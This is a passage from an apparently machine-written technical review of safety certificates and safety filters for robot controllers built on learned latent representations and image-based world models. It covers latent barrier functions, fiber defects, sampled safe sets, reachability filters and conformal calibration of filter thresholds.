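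State estimation also requires the designer to choose which variables to estimate in advance. That is easy for a drone or a car but much harder for a heap of chopped carrots or a crumpled towel, because no short list of measurements describes everything that matters for the next action.

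## Does a certificate on a learned representation protect the real system?

An encoder is a learned function that compresses an observation into a short vector, called the latent. It saves the designer from choosing the state variables, and checking a certificate on two or three latent numbers takes far less computation than checking one on thousands of pixels. But the proof applies only to a learned model that predicts the next latent. In 2025 and 2026, researchers worked out when it also covers the physical system. The proof can fail to carry over in two ways. The model may predict the next latent wrongly, or the encoder may give a safe state and an unsafe state the same latent.

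The theory treats the latent as a function of the physical state, z = E(x). If a camera image depends only on the state, the theory can still apply, with E representing the camera and the encoder network together. In most of the experiments below, however, the encoder received the state variables directly.

### The latent-model error

A latent model predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. Lutkus and colleagues compare the model's prediction from the encoding of a state x with the encoding of x', the state the real system reaches next. The latent-model error γ is the largest distance between these two latents over all states x in a region, with a policy that chooses actions from the latent alone.

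Let φ be a barrier function on the latents. In the model, each step satisfies φ(z') ≥ (1 − α)φ(z), the same condition as in state space. If L is the Lipschitz constant of φ, a prediction error of γ can change φ by at most Lγ. The real system therefore satisfies

φ(E(x')) ≥ (1 − α) φ(E(x)) − Lγ.

If φ is −m, the barrier condition raises it by at least αm in the next step, and the model error lowers it by at most Lγ. These effects balance at m = Lγ/α, so a system that starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α never falls below that value. With L = 1, γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2, the margin Lγ/α is 0.1. A smaller α increases the margin because the condition then corrects a smaller fraction of the shortfall at each step.

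The same margin applies in continuous time, where α is a rate and can be larger than 1.

### Latents that no unsafe state shares

Keeping the latent in the region where φ ≥ −Lγ/α protects the system only if the latents in that region belong only to safe states. Lutkus and colleagues therefore define an induced safe set, the set of latents that no unsafe state produces, so any state whose latent is in this set is safe. Their safety theorem requires the whole region to lie inside the induced safe set.

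A drone flying towards a wall shows how the two requirements differ. If the encoder keeps the drone's distance from the wall but discards its speed, the latent still shows whether the drone has crashed, so the induced safe set contains every positive distance. But the model cannot predict the next distance well. If the speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, the drone covers up to 1 metre in a tenth of a second, so even the best single prediction can be off by half a metre.

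If the encoder instead keeps the speed and discards the distance, γ can be exactly zero, because the next speed depends only on the current speed and the action. But a drone with a given speed could be anywhere, including at the wall, so every latent corresponds to at least one unsafe state. The induced safe set is therefore empty, even though a designer comparing encoders only by γ would prefer this one.

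### Tests with two and three latent numbers

In their first test, Lutkus and colleagues trained an encoder to compress the four state variables of a simulated cart-pole into two latent numbers. They then designed a controller and trained a Lyapunov function V on the latents. In the model, each step reduced V to at most a fraction ρ of its previous value. By the same reasoning as for the barrier, V in the real system then falls until it is at most Lγ/(1 − ρ).

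With estimates of L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85, this limit is about 3.1. According to the theorem, a cart-pole that starts with V below 6.71 should end up below 3.1. Measuring the effect of the model error on V directly, instead of multiplying L by γ, lowered the limit to 1.93. In simulation, the controller recovered from a much larger set of starting states and came much closer to the goal than these figures implied. The constants came from grids and simulated runs, and Lutkus and colleagues say they did not rigorously verify the system's stability.

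Even with a perfect latent model, V could show only that the two latent numbers approach zero. Many different cart-pole states have a latent of zero, and the theorem does not rule out drift among them. In the simulations, the system reached the upright position anyway, which the theory could not explain.

The second test used two vehicles and a hand-written encoder. The state has six variables, the position and heading of each vehicle. The latent has three, the vehicles' relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. The other vehicle drives straight ahead at constant speed. An unknown disturbance of up to 1 pushes the controlled vehicle, so γ = 1. The barrier function is the distance between the vehicles minus a chosen threshold, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1/2, so a filter must enforce a distance of 5 to keep the vehicles 4.5 apart. In the simulation, the disturbance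 always pushed the vehicles together, but the controlled vehicle still reached its target without coming too close to the other.

This example works well because the latent contains the distance, the only quantity that safety depends on. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, take a similar approach without a learned encoder. They design a barrier function for a simple model and add a margin for its mismatch with the full system, in their case a quadrotor. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work.

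### How much can safety vary within one latent?

Each latent is either inside or outside the induced safe set. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) replaces this binary classification with a number. This paper is separate from the maze study that Mootz and Akhavian wrote with Amani.

Let h(x) be the true safety margin of a state x, which is negative if x is unsafe. A fiber is the set of all states that the encoder E maps to the same latent. The latent barrier φ has the same value for every state in a fiber, even though h can differ between those states. Mootz and colleagues call φ a certificate if it never exceeds the true margin, meaning that φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x the system can reach.

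To measure the variation, they choose a reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D is the furthest that h falls below its value at the reference state, among all states on the fiber that the system can reach. States safer than the reference don't count. If φ is no higher than h at every reference state, then

h(x) ≥ h(reference) − D ≥ φ(E(x)) − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D),

where the last step uses the limit on φ from the previous theorem and the largest D over all fibers.

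This lower limit is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. The designer has to raise the filter's threshold for φ by enough to offset it. If Lγ/α is 0.1 and D is 0.4, the filter must aim to keep φ at or above 0.5. Model error may let φ fall to 0.4, and the true margin h may be another 0.4 lower, which still leaves h at 0 or above. The designer also has to check that the available actions are strong enough to satisfy the barrier condition with the stricter threshold.

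### A failure that no monitor can detect

Mootz and colleagues then prove that for some systems no certificate exists, however good the latent model is. Their example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂.

The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so z = x₁. The true safety margin is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ is positive. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself.

In two runs, x₁ starts at 0 and the policy always chooses u = 0. In the first run, x₂ also starts at 0, so nothing changes and h stays at 1. In the second run, x₂ starts at 0.01. With a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, x₂ grows as 0.01eᵗ, and the system becomes unsafe after about 5.3 seconds. After 10 seconds, h is about −109, and h keeps falling without limit.

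The latent is 0 throughout both runs. A certificate would need a single value φ(0) that never exceeds h in either run, but h has no lower bound in the second, so no such value exists.

The model dz/dt = u is exactly right, so γ = 0, and a monitor that checks the model's predictions finds no error. No monitor that receives only latents and actions can detect the failure, even if it stores the whole history, because its inputs are identical in both runs. To fix the problem, the designer has to change what the encoder keeps.

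This example does not contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every latent in the example is the encoding of at least one unsafe state, so the induced safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

The impossibility proof needs three properties together, and without any one of them the designer has a way out:

- The hidden variable never affects the latent. If the first equation were dx₁/dt = u + c x₂, the agent could calculate x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c from the latent's motion. For small c this is fragile. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured speed of the latent becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.
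- The hidden variable is unstable. If it stayed within a fixed range, the designer could allow for the worst value in that range.
- Safety keeps getting worse as the hidden variable grows. If h contained ℓ tanh(x₂) instead of ℓx₂, the loss could never exceed ℓ. The function φ(z) = 1 − z − ℓ would then be a valid certificate even though x₂ is hidden and unstable.

### Hidden variables that settle down

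If a is positive, the hidden variable x₂ settles at a steady value instead of growing forever. Mootz and colleagues hold the latent at z = 0.5 and vary a, with b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and no control action. x₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards 0.5/a. The latent barrier φ(z) = 1 − z does not depend on x₂, so it stays at 0.5, while the true margin is 0.5 − 0.5x₂. The rows for 0.25 and 0.1 follow from the same formulas.

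| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier | Worst true margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | None | 0.5 | No lower limit |

The fiber defect D accounts for the whole difference between the last two columns. At a = 0.8, taking x₂ = 0 as the reference state gives D = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The bound φ − D is then 0.1, which equals the worst true margin.

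For more complicated systems, the designer may not know which hidden states are reachable. Mootz and colleagues give a general condition that keeps D finite, which is that the hidden dynamics are contracting. This means that any two hidden states move closer together at a rate of at least *a* when they receive the same latent and action. Errors in the designer's knowledge of the hidden state therefore fade over time. If the hidden variables start within V₀ of zero, and the latent and action push them at a speed of at most κ, they always stay within V₀ + κ/*a* of zero.

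The resulting limit on D can be loose. In the example with a = 0.8, V₀ is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, so the hidden variable stays within 0.8 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.425 of zero. The general formula allows two states to be at opposite ends of this range, 2.85 apart, which gives D ≤ 0.5 × 2.85 = 1.425, although the true value is 0.4. With the looser figure, the guaranteed margin is −0.925, so the designer could not show that the system is safe, even though it is.

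### An exact test for linear systems

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues give a criterion that answers this question in almost every case. A linear system's motion is a sum of independent patterns, called modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate. Some modes may be hidden, meaning that they never affect the latent. The criterion requires that the safety margin not depend on any hidden mode that grows.

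If the criterion holds, every latent barrier that meets the theorem's conditions protects the real system up to a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. Both results assume that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden mode is exactly on the border between growth and decay. The second also requires mild conditions on the starting states.

The controller cannot correct for a hidden mode. Two states that differ only in that mode produce the same latents, so they receive the same actions, and the difference between them evolves as if there were no controller. Giving the controller a memory of past latents does not help, just as it did not help the monitor.

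If the dynamics are known, the designer can check the criterion with standard linear algebra before training a policy. The criterion is weaker than requiring the encoder to keep every unstable mode. If ℓ were 0 in the two-variable example, x₂ could grow forever without affecting safety.

Kim and colleagues instead measured how much an observation reveals about whether the current state is safe. Their robot had to lift a pan of wax before it overheated. They estimated that colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and infrared images about 80%. Mootz and colleagues point out that such a measure leaves out how the variable missing from the observation changes over time, which can determine whether a certificate exists.

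### A cart that rolls off its track

Mootz and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated cart-pole. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track, and the safety margin is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. They started with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed.

In this frictionless model, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. The two latents are therefore enough to predict the next latents exactly, and γ is again 0. Two runs started with the pole leaning 0.1 radians (about 6°). In the first, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the second, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

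The linear criterion does not cover this system because a coasting cart is a borderline case, with a speed that neither grows nor decays. The direct argument still works, because if the pole is upright and the cart is already rolling, the latent stays at zero and the controller does nothing while the cart rolls without limit.

They then trained sixty encoders to compress all four state variables into two latents, using data from 40 eight-second runs of an expert controller that knew the full state. Thirty plain encoders were trained to support a latent model and to imitate the expert's actions. The other thirty were also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent by a linear formula. The typical error in the recovered position was 13.9 centimetres for the plain encoders and 0.6 centimetres for the others.

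All but one of the 60 resulting controllers kept the cart on the track in every test. The exception used a plain encoder, which Mootz and colleagues left out of the main comparison. In its failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier's value was still 0.26.

| | Plain encoders (29) | Encoders trained to retain position (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent-model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
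| Median estimated fiber defect D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 | 29 |

The bound counts as usable if it would still show that h ≥ 0 for some latents after subtracting both margins. The latent-model error does not identify the better encoders, and was slightly higher for them on average. The fiber defect separates the two groups completely. Since h ranges from 0 to 1 on the track, a defect of 0.8 uses up most of the available margin. The plain encoders gave states near the centre of the track almost the same latents as states about 1.5 metres away.

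The count of 29 depends on setting the rate α to 4. At this rate, the margin Lγ/α averaged 0.345 for the encoders that retained the position. At α = 1, the margin is four times as large, about 1.4, which exceeds the maximum possible value of h, and only 3 of the 30 encoders had a usable bound. At α = 8, all 30 had one. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of the four rates tested.

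These encoders take the true state variables as input, not images. Their training also used true states, their rates of change and an expert with full knowledge of the state, none of which an agent with only a camera would have. Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from sampled runs and did not certify them. Their estimate of D can be too high or too low, because it compares states with similar rather than identical latents and may miss parts of a fiber. The experiment therefore shows which encoders might support a certificate, but it does not certify any of them.

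Extending the method to images would require more than a larger network. The theory assumes that the encoder is a fixed, smooth function of the current state, but many world models combine the current image with a memory of earlier ones. To estimate D, the designer also needs the true safety margins of states with similar latents. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian examine this kind of overlap in images in their maze study.

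### Training an encoder to keep the unstable modes

The cart-pole encoders retained the position because the designer knew it mattered and added it to the training objective. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine whether encoders trained with more general objectives retain what a controller needs. Both papers concern stability, which is more demanding than safety because the encoder must keep every unstable mode, even if the safety margin does not depend on it.

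*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that learn to predict the next latent without reconstructing the image. An encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent, so training also includes a term that keeps the latents spread out. The paper proves that an encoder can achieve the best possible score on both objectives and still discard every unstable mode of a linear system. This is possible because the stable modes can be predicted without the unstable ones, and their latents can be as spread out as the training requires.

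Toso and colleagues address this by training the model to infer the agent's actions from the latents at the start and end of a short sequence. If the model does this perfectly, the encoder cannot have discarded anything that the actions affect within that time. The proof is for linear systems. They also report benefits on three simulated visual tasks, although the encoder received some direct measurements of the state along with the images.

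*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) addresses the gap left by the 2025 cart-pole test. The method trains the model to reconstruct the full state many steps ahead from its predicted latents, which penalizes discarding an unstable mode. A mode that grows by 20% per step, like the braking system without brakes, is almost 1,500 times larger after 40 steps, so leaving it out causes a large reconstruction error.

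For linear systems, a controller designed on latents trained to reconstruct future states provably stabilises the real system if training reaches its optimum, the prediction horizon is long enough, and the latent space has enough dimensions to represent every mode that does not decay. Reconstructing only one step ahead is not enough in general, and predicting latents without reconstructing the state can fail at any horizon.

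They tested both objectives on a simulated flexible arm with 40 state variables and one unstable mode. The controller based on reconstruction brought the arm back upright even when parts of it started more than 120° from vertical. With the controller based on latent prediction alone, the arm hit the ground within half a second. The encoders again received the full state, and the arm is nonlinear, so the proof does not cover this result.

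### Certifying sets of states

A certificate that checks one latent at a time also ignores sensor error. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace the estimated state with a box that contains every state consistent with the sensor readings. They then calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain all the corresponding latents and use the lowest barrier value in that region.

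In one simulation, a quadrotor had to carry a load on a rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The encoder compressed 16 state variables into 8 latents, and three barrier functions covered the vertical clearance, the sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The set-based filter got the quadrotor through the gate in all five test scenarios. A filter that checked only the estimated state succeeded in one, and a filter with the same fixed safety margin for all three barriers succeeded in two. Sensor error affected the vertical barrier about 12 times as much as the swing barrier, so the fixed margin was too small for the vertical barrier and larger than necessary for the swing barrier.

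The proof does not cover these flights, because the latent model was too inaccurate. Its largest measured error was 2.46, and subtracting the effect of this error left a negative guaranteed margin for all three barriers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are empirical. Their boxes also don't solve the problem of fibers. A better sensor makes the box smaller, but it does not separate distant states that share a latent.

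Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, include the fibers in the proof. States on the same fiber may move to different latents, so the model returns a set of possible next latents instead of a single prediction. They divide the latent space into cells and record, for each one, every cell the system might enter next. A cell counts as unsafe if it might contain the latent of an unsafe state. A starting cell passes only if every possible path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell.

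In the largest test, a neural network steered a simulated robot around obstacles using 24 distance readings and the direction to the goal. The verification method compressed the 24 readings and the robot's two position coordinates into two latent variables, and verified about 48% of the latent space.

The theorem holds with a chosen confidence, 99.999% in the tests, but like the early Gaussian-process methods, it relies on a bound on the RKHS norm of the latent dynamics. The encoder must be a convex function, which allows the safe and unsafe regions to be mapped correctly but limits what the encoder can represent. The method also checks a finished controller rather than one that is still learning, and it does not yet handle noise. The 24 distance readings resemble a camera-based agent's input, but the encoder also received the robot's true position.

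## How do safe sets and safety filters learned from images work, and how often do they fail?

From 2021, well before the theory of latent certificates was worked out, researchers adapted the older safe-learning methods to latents learned from camera images. They started with sampled safe sets and cost limits, and later added barrier functions and reachability filters. Each adapted method replaces something the original proof relied on, such as a known model or an exact safe set, with trained neural networks. The original proofs therefore no longer apply, and the main evidence of safety is how often the methods fail in tests.

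### A safe set drawn by a classifier

Rosolia and Borrelli's sampled safe set consists of states from which the system has already reached its goal. Wilcox and colleagues keep this idea in their algorithm LS3 (Latent Space Safe Sets) but replace the convex hull with a classifier. An encoder compresses each image into a latent vector of 32 numbers, and the classifier, a neural network, estimates how likely that vector is to belong to a successful run.

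Labelling states only by the outcome of their run would be misleading. If a run goes well at first and fails near the end, even its harmless early states would count as unsuccessful. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier f towards the target

max{ s, γ f(next state) },

where s is 1 for states from successful runs and 0 for all others, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose a state comes from a failed run, but the classifier gives the next state a score of 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.81 instead of 0.

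To choose an action, the agent samples at least 1,000 action sequences of three to five steps and simulates each 20 times with a learned latent model. It refines the best sequences over five rounds, takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. The plan must end in the safe set, and the predicted probability of violating a constraint must not exceed 20% at any step.

Unlike Rosolia and Borrelli's method, LS3 does not guarantee that a safe plan always exists. Their agent could repeat the recorded actions from any stored state, but a new latent state with a high classifier score has no recorded actions. If no candidate plan ends in the safe set, LS3 multiplies the required score by 0.8 and searches again. Three failed searches lower the requirement from 0.8 to 0.41.

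Wilcox and colleagues tested LS3 on three simulated tasks. A point had to move around an obstacle, a two-joint arm had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone, and a robot had to push three blocks forward without knocking them off a table. The agent started with recorded successes and staged violations. The table gives averages over all training runs, with and without the requirement that plans end in the safe set.

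| Task | Success with safe set | Violations with safe set | Success without | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 0.5% | 81.8% | 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 10.2% | 73.6% | 24.7% |
| Pushing | 64.8% | 10.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |

The safe set improved both rates on every task, but an agent with a 10.7% violation rate would still violate a constraint in about 27 of 250 runs. A violation rate is also hard to interpret without the success rate. A standard learning algorithm that started from the same kind of demonstrations violated constraints in only 3.3% of the pushing runs, but it completed the task in just 42.5% of them. Wilcox and colleagues think it had fewer violations because it spent less time near the dangerous states.

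In a physical test, a surgical robot guided a cable around an obstacle to a target. Software first isolated the cable in each image by colour. LS3 soon completed the task more efficiently than in its demonstrations. It also succeeded more often and had fewer violations than two other algorithms, neither of which learned the task. Wilcox and colleagues report the success and violation rates only as graphs, from three training runs.

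### Cost limits and barrier penalties

Hogewind and colleagues use a weaker safety requirement, a constrained Markov decision process, which limits only the average cost per episode. Their algorithm, Safe SLAC, summarises the sequence of images in 232 numbers and learns to predict the next image, the reward and the cost. A network called the safety critic estimates the future cost of each action, and the policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times this cost. The weight λ rises when an episode exceeds the cost limit and falls when one stays below it.

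When Hogewind and colleagues adjusted λ using the critic's estimates, errors in those estimates prevented the agent from learning a safe policy. They instead use the actual cost of each episode, so λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Their method, Safe SLAC, also begins with 60,000 steps of random actions. By contrast, the Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues kept every intermediate policy within the limit when the dynamics were known.

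They tested it on six Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The final policies met the limit on nearly all of them. On one task, with a robot called Doggo, the policy slightly exceeded the limit until the researchers tripled the learning rate of λ, which also reduced the reward. In another task, the agent had to push a box that blocked its camera's view. It learned a safe policy but earned little reward, while algorithms that used other sensors earned much more.

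Zhan and colleagues argue that a limit on total cost is too soft for dangers that the agent must avoid at every step. They train a barrier function B together with the policy. B should be positive on latents that a learned predictor classifies as safe and negative on those it classifies as unsafe. For the expected next latent z', it should also satisfy

B(z') − B(z) + αB(z') > 0.

If α is a constant, this means B(z') must be greater than B(z)/(1 + α). With α = 0.25, B may fall by up to a fifth in one step.

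The barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues checks every action before the system carries it out. Zhan and colleagues use their barrier only during training, to penalise the policy for breaking the three conditions, so nothing blocks an unsafe action before the agent takes it. They consider some violations unavoidable when an agent in an unknown environment has only one forward-facing camera.

On the same six tasks, their final policies had lower costs than those of Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, an earlier image-based method. Their agent also had fewer violations during training on five of the six tasks. These results are evidence that the barrier penalty helps, but they don't show that the agent stays in a safe set.

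### What ActSafe proves, and what it runs on images

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) presents a safety theorem and an agent that learns from images, but the theorem does not apply to that agent.

The theorem is about an agent that observes the full state and models the dynamics with a Gaussian process (GP). The agent starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a policy only if the expected cost would stay within the limit under all dynamics that are plausible according to the GP. In the first phase of training, it chooses the policy from this set that should visit the most uncertain states and actions. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, so the agent can add more policies to the set. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward.

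With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy within ε of the best one it can safely reach. Unlike the theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues, this guarantee allows random noise in the dynamics. It still requires Lipschitz continuity and a bound on the RKHS norm. It also limits only the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can exceed the limit.

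The guarantee of finding a good policy may require a very large number of episodes. The bound contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes. The bound also requires n/(γβ⁴) to exceed a fixed value, where n is the number of episodes and γ is the information gain. Since β² grows like γ, n must grow faster than γ³. With the growth rates given earlier, a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 meets this condition only when there are one or two inputs. Even a pendulum with one motor has three. The safety guarantee does not depend on this condition.

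For images, As and colleagues replace the GP with several neural-network world models. A policy counts as safe if even the most pessimistic model predicts a cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 12, 14, 15, 18 and 22. The policy passes, but if all five models share the same error, the true cost could be 40. The theorem assumes a valid bound on the GP's error, which rules out such an error, but the image version has no such bound.

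The image version also has no initial set of safe policies. It starts with a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which the researchers do not penalise violations. They argue that a real agent could collect this data under supervision, and note that it makes up less than 5% of the training data.

With the GP, ActSafe had no safety violations while exploring a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes. A version that used only the GP's mean prediction and ignored its uncertainty did have violations. In Safety Gym, the image version had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, although it earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. These results support planning for the worst of several models, even without a proof of safety.

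### Reachability inside a world model

The cost limits above let an agent accumulate some violations. A reachability filter instead tries to prevent every failure, by recognising states from which failure is inevitable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* builds such a filter from three learned parts:

1. A world model learns from recorded runs to encode images and to predict how each action changes the latent.
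2. A failure classifier ℓ learns from labelled images to return positive values for safe latents and negative ones for failures. People only have to label failures they can see, such as spilled sweets.
3. A safety value V and a safety policy learn by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so this stage causes no further failures on the real machine.

The value satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z')] }.

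With γ = 1, this is the earlier reachability equation, except that it averages over the possible next latents. A γ below 1 makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose ℓ is −1 in failure states and 1 in all others. A state that will inevitably fail in n steps then has the value 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, this value is positive for n = 69 or more, so the filter would treat the state as safe.

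When the agent proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent. If that latent's value, V, is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. Fisac and Akametalu computed V on a grid of two state variables, but the latents here have 544 numbers in one test and 98,304 in another, which is too many for a grid. According to the paper, the practical version has no formal guarantee because all three parts can contain errors.

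The first test used the simulated car from the earlier comparison of safety policies. The car has only three state variables, so the researchers could compute the exact safe set. The image-based value function misclassified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for a learned value function that used the true state. The image-based function was more cautious overall, so it misclassified more of the safe states as unsafe. Its input also included the car's heading as a number, so the filter did not have to infer the heading from the image.

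In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and increased safe successes from 64% to 80%. With a strict threshold, a filter based on expected future cost reduced violations to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

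The third test had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles sweets. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 safe pickups and 150 pickups that spilled sweets. The researchers deliberately trained a flawed policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were one sweet each, and the fourth was about a quarter of the bag. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

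The filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two types of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold different sweets. With one type, it intervened before the spill but too late to stop it. The researchers suggest that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the world model had no data on how the stiffer ones move.

### Failures missing from the training data

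A gap in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. In another version of the car test, the training data contained no right turns. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous case. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the researchers simulated a path into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

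Checking whether the predicted latent looks unusual would not catch this error, because the predicted image shows an ordinary safe scene. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty of each transition, using the current latent and the proposed action. They train several networks to predict the next latent and compute

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

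Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The spread then reflects randomness or information missing from the images, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the combined prediction is much wider than the individual ones and u is large. This suggests the training data did not cover the situation.

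The filter treats transitions with high uncertainty as failures. It replaces the safety margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is a threshold that Seo and colleagues set by conformal calibration. With ℓ(z) = 0.8, κ = 1, ε = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the margin is −0.2, so the transition counts as a failure even though the classifier considers the latent safe. The reachability value then includes these failures, so the filter also avoids states from which the agent would inevitably end up in an unfamiliar situation.

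Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three vision-based tasks in simulation and on hardware, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the robot arm remotely. They report that it detected risks early and steered the robot back to familiar situations. However, the filter relies on differences between the networks' predictions, so u stays low if they all make the same wrong prediction.

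The filter also limits exploration. SafeOpt and ActSafe expand their safe sets by trying uncertain choices, but this filter keeps the robot away from unfamiliar transitions. The region where the robot may operate therefore cannot grow until someone collects new data and retrains the filter.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The latent reachability filter does nothing until the last moment, then switches to a policy that optimizes only for safety. A barrier filter would make the smallest correction that keeps enough of the safety margin, so the robot could continue with its task. In theory, a reachability value function can serve as the barrier function. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the usual training makes the value function unsuitable for this, for two reasons.

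One reason is that the failure classifier's output changes abruptly at the edge of the failure set. Suppose the braking system has a margin of 1 for |x| ≤ 8 and −1 beyond that. Without discounting, V is 1 everywhere in the safe set from −5 to 5 and −1 outside it. At x = 4, full braking leads to 3.8 and u = 0.2 leads to 5, and V is 1 in both cases. A barrier condition that requires the agent to keep 80% of the current value therefore allows both actions. The filter intervenes only when an action would leave the safe set, as the filter it was meant to improve on already did.

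Nakamura and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of V is at most that of ℓ multiplied by

max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) },

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. A smooth margin is therefore enough to make V smooth. They also conclude that a smooth margin is necessary, but an upper bound alone does not prove this.

The theorem requires γL < 1, so γ must be below about 0.83 for the braking system, where L = 1.2. With γ = 0.8 and the margin of ±1 used above, a state that will inevitably fail in four steps already has a positive value. For systems that amplify small differences, the theorem therefore applies only when the filter gives very little weight to future failures.

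The other reason is that V learns mainly from the actions of the safety policy. If that policy avoids grasping the bag, V learns little about which ways of grasping it are safe. A barrier filter needs this information because it compares actions close to the one the task policy proposes.

Nakamura and colleagues address both problems without collecting new labels. They add a training penalty that encourages the margin to change gradually between safe and failed examples, and they take half of the training runs for V from the task policy. In a simulated car test, the barrier filter's average correction was then 45% smaller than the switching filter's, but only 13% smaller without the penalty. All 100 runs with the penalty were safe, compared with 41% of the runs without a filter.

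The real robot arm attempted the Skittles task 60 times with each filter. A trial counts as stalled if the robot spills nothing but fails to lift the bag.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without the penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter with the penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

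All three filters prevented spills, but only the one with the smoother margin helped the robot complete the task more often. Even zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of almost 5%. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, a barrier filter trained without data from the task policy allowed spills in 20% of trials.

The filter compares thousands of possible actions at each step. Predicting the outcome of each action with the world model would be too slow, and the graphics card ran out of memory at 50 actions. The trained value function can score 7,600 actions directly in about 10 milliseconds. But the value function is another learned approximation, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal safety guarantee. They also found that the filter sometimes pushed the task policy into unfamiliar situations, where the policy was less likely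 to succeed.

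## What can statistical calibration promise about an image-based filter?

Most of the filters in the previous section compare a learned score with a threshold, which the designer often tunes by hand. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from recorded failures and limits how often the filter accepts an unsafe action. This limit holds for any encoder and classifier, even badly trained ones, so it is one of the few guarantees a designer can prove about an image-based filter.

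### A threshold from recorded failures

Suppose a network gives every proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses actions that score at or above a threshold. To accept an unsafe action with probability at most δ, the designer takes four steps:

1. Finish training the encoder and the network, and then leave both unchanged.
2. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training, and compute their scores.
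3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.

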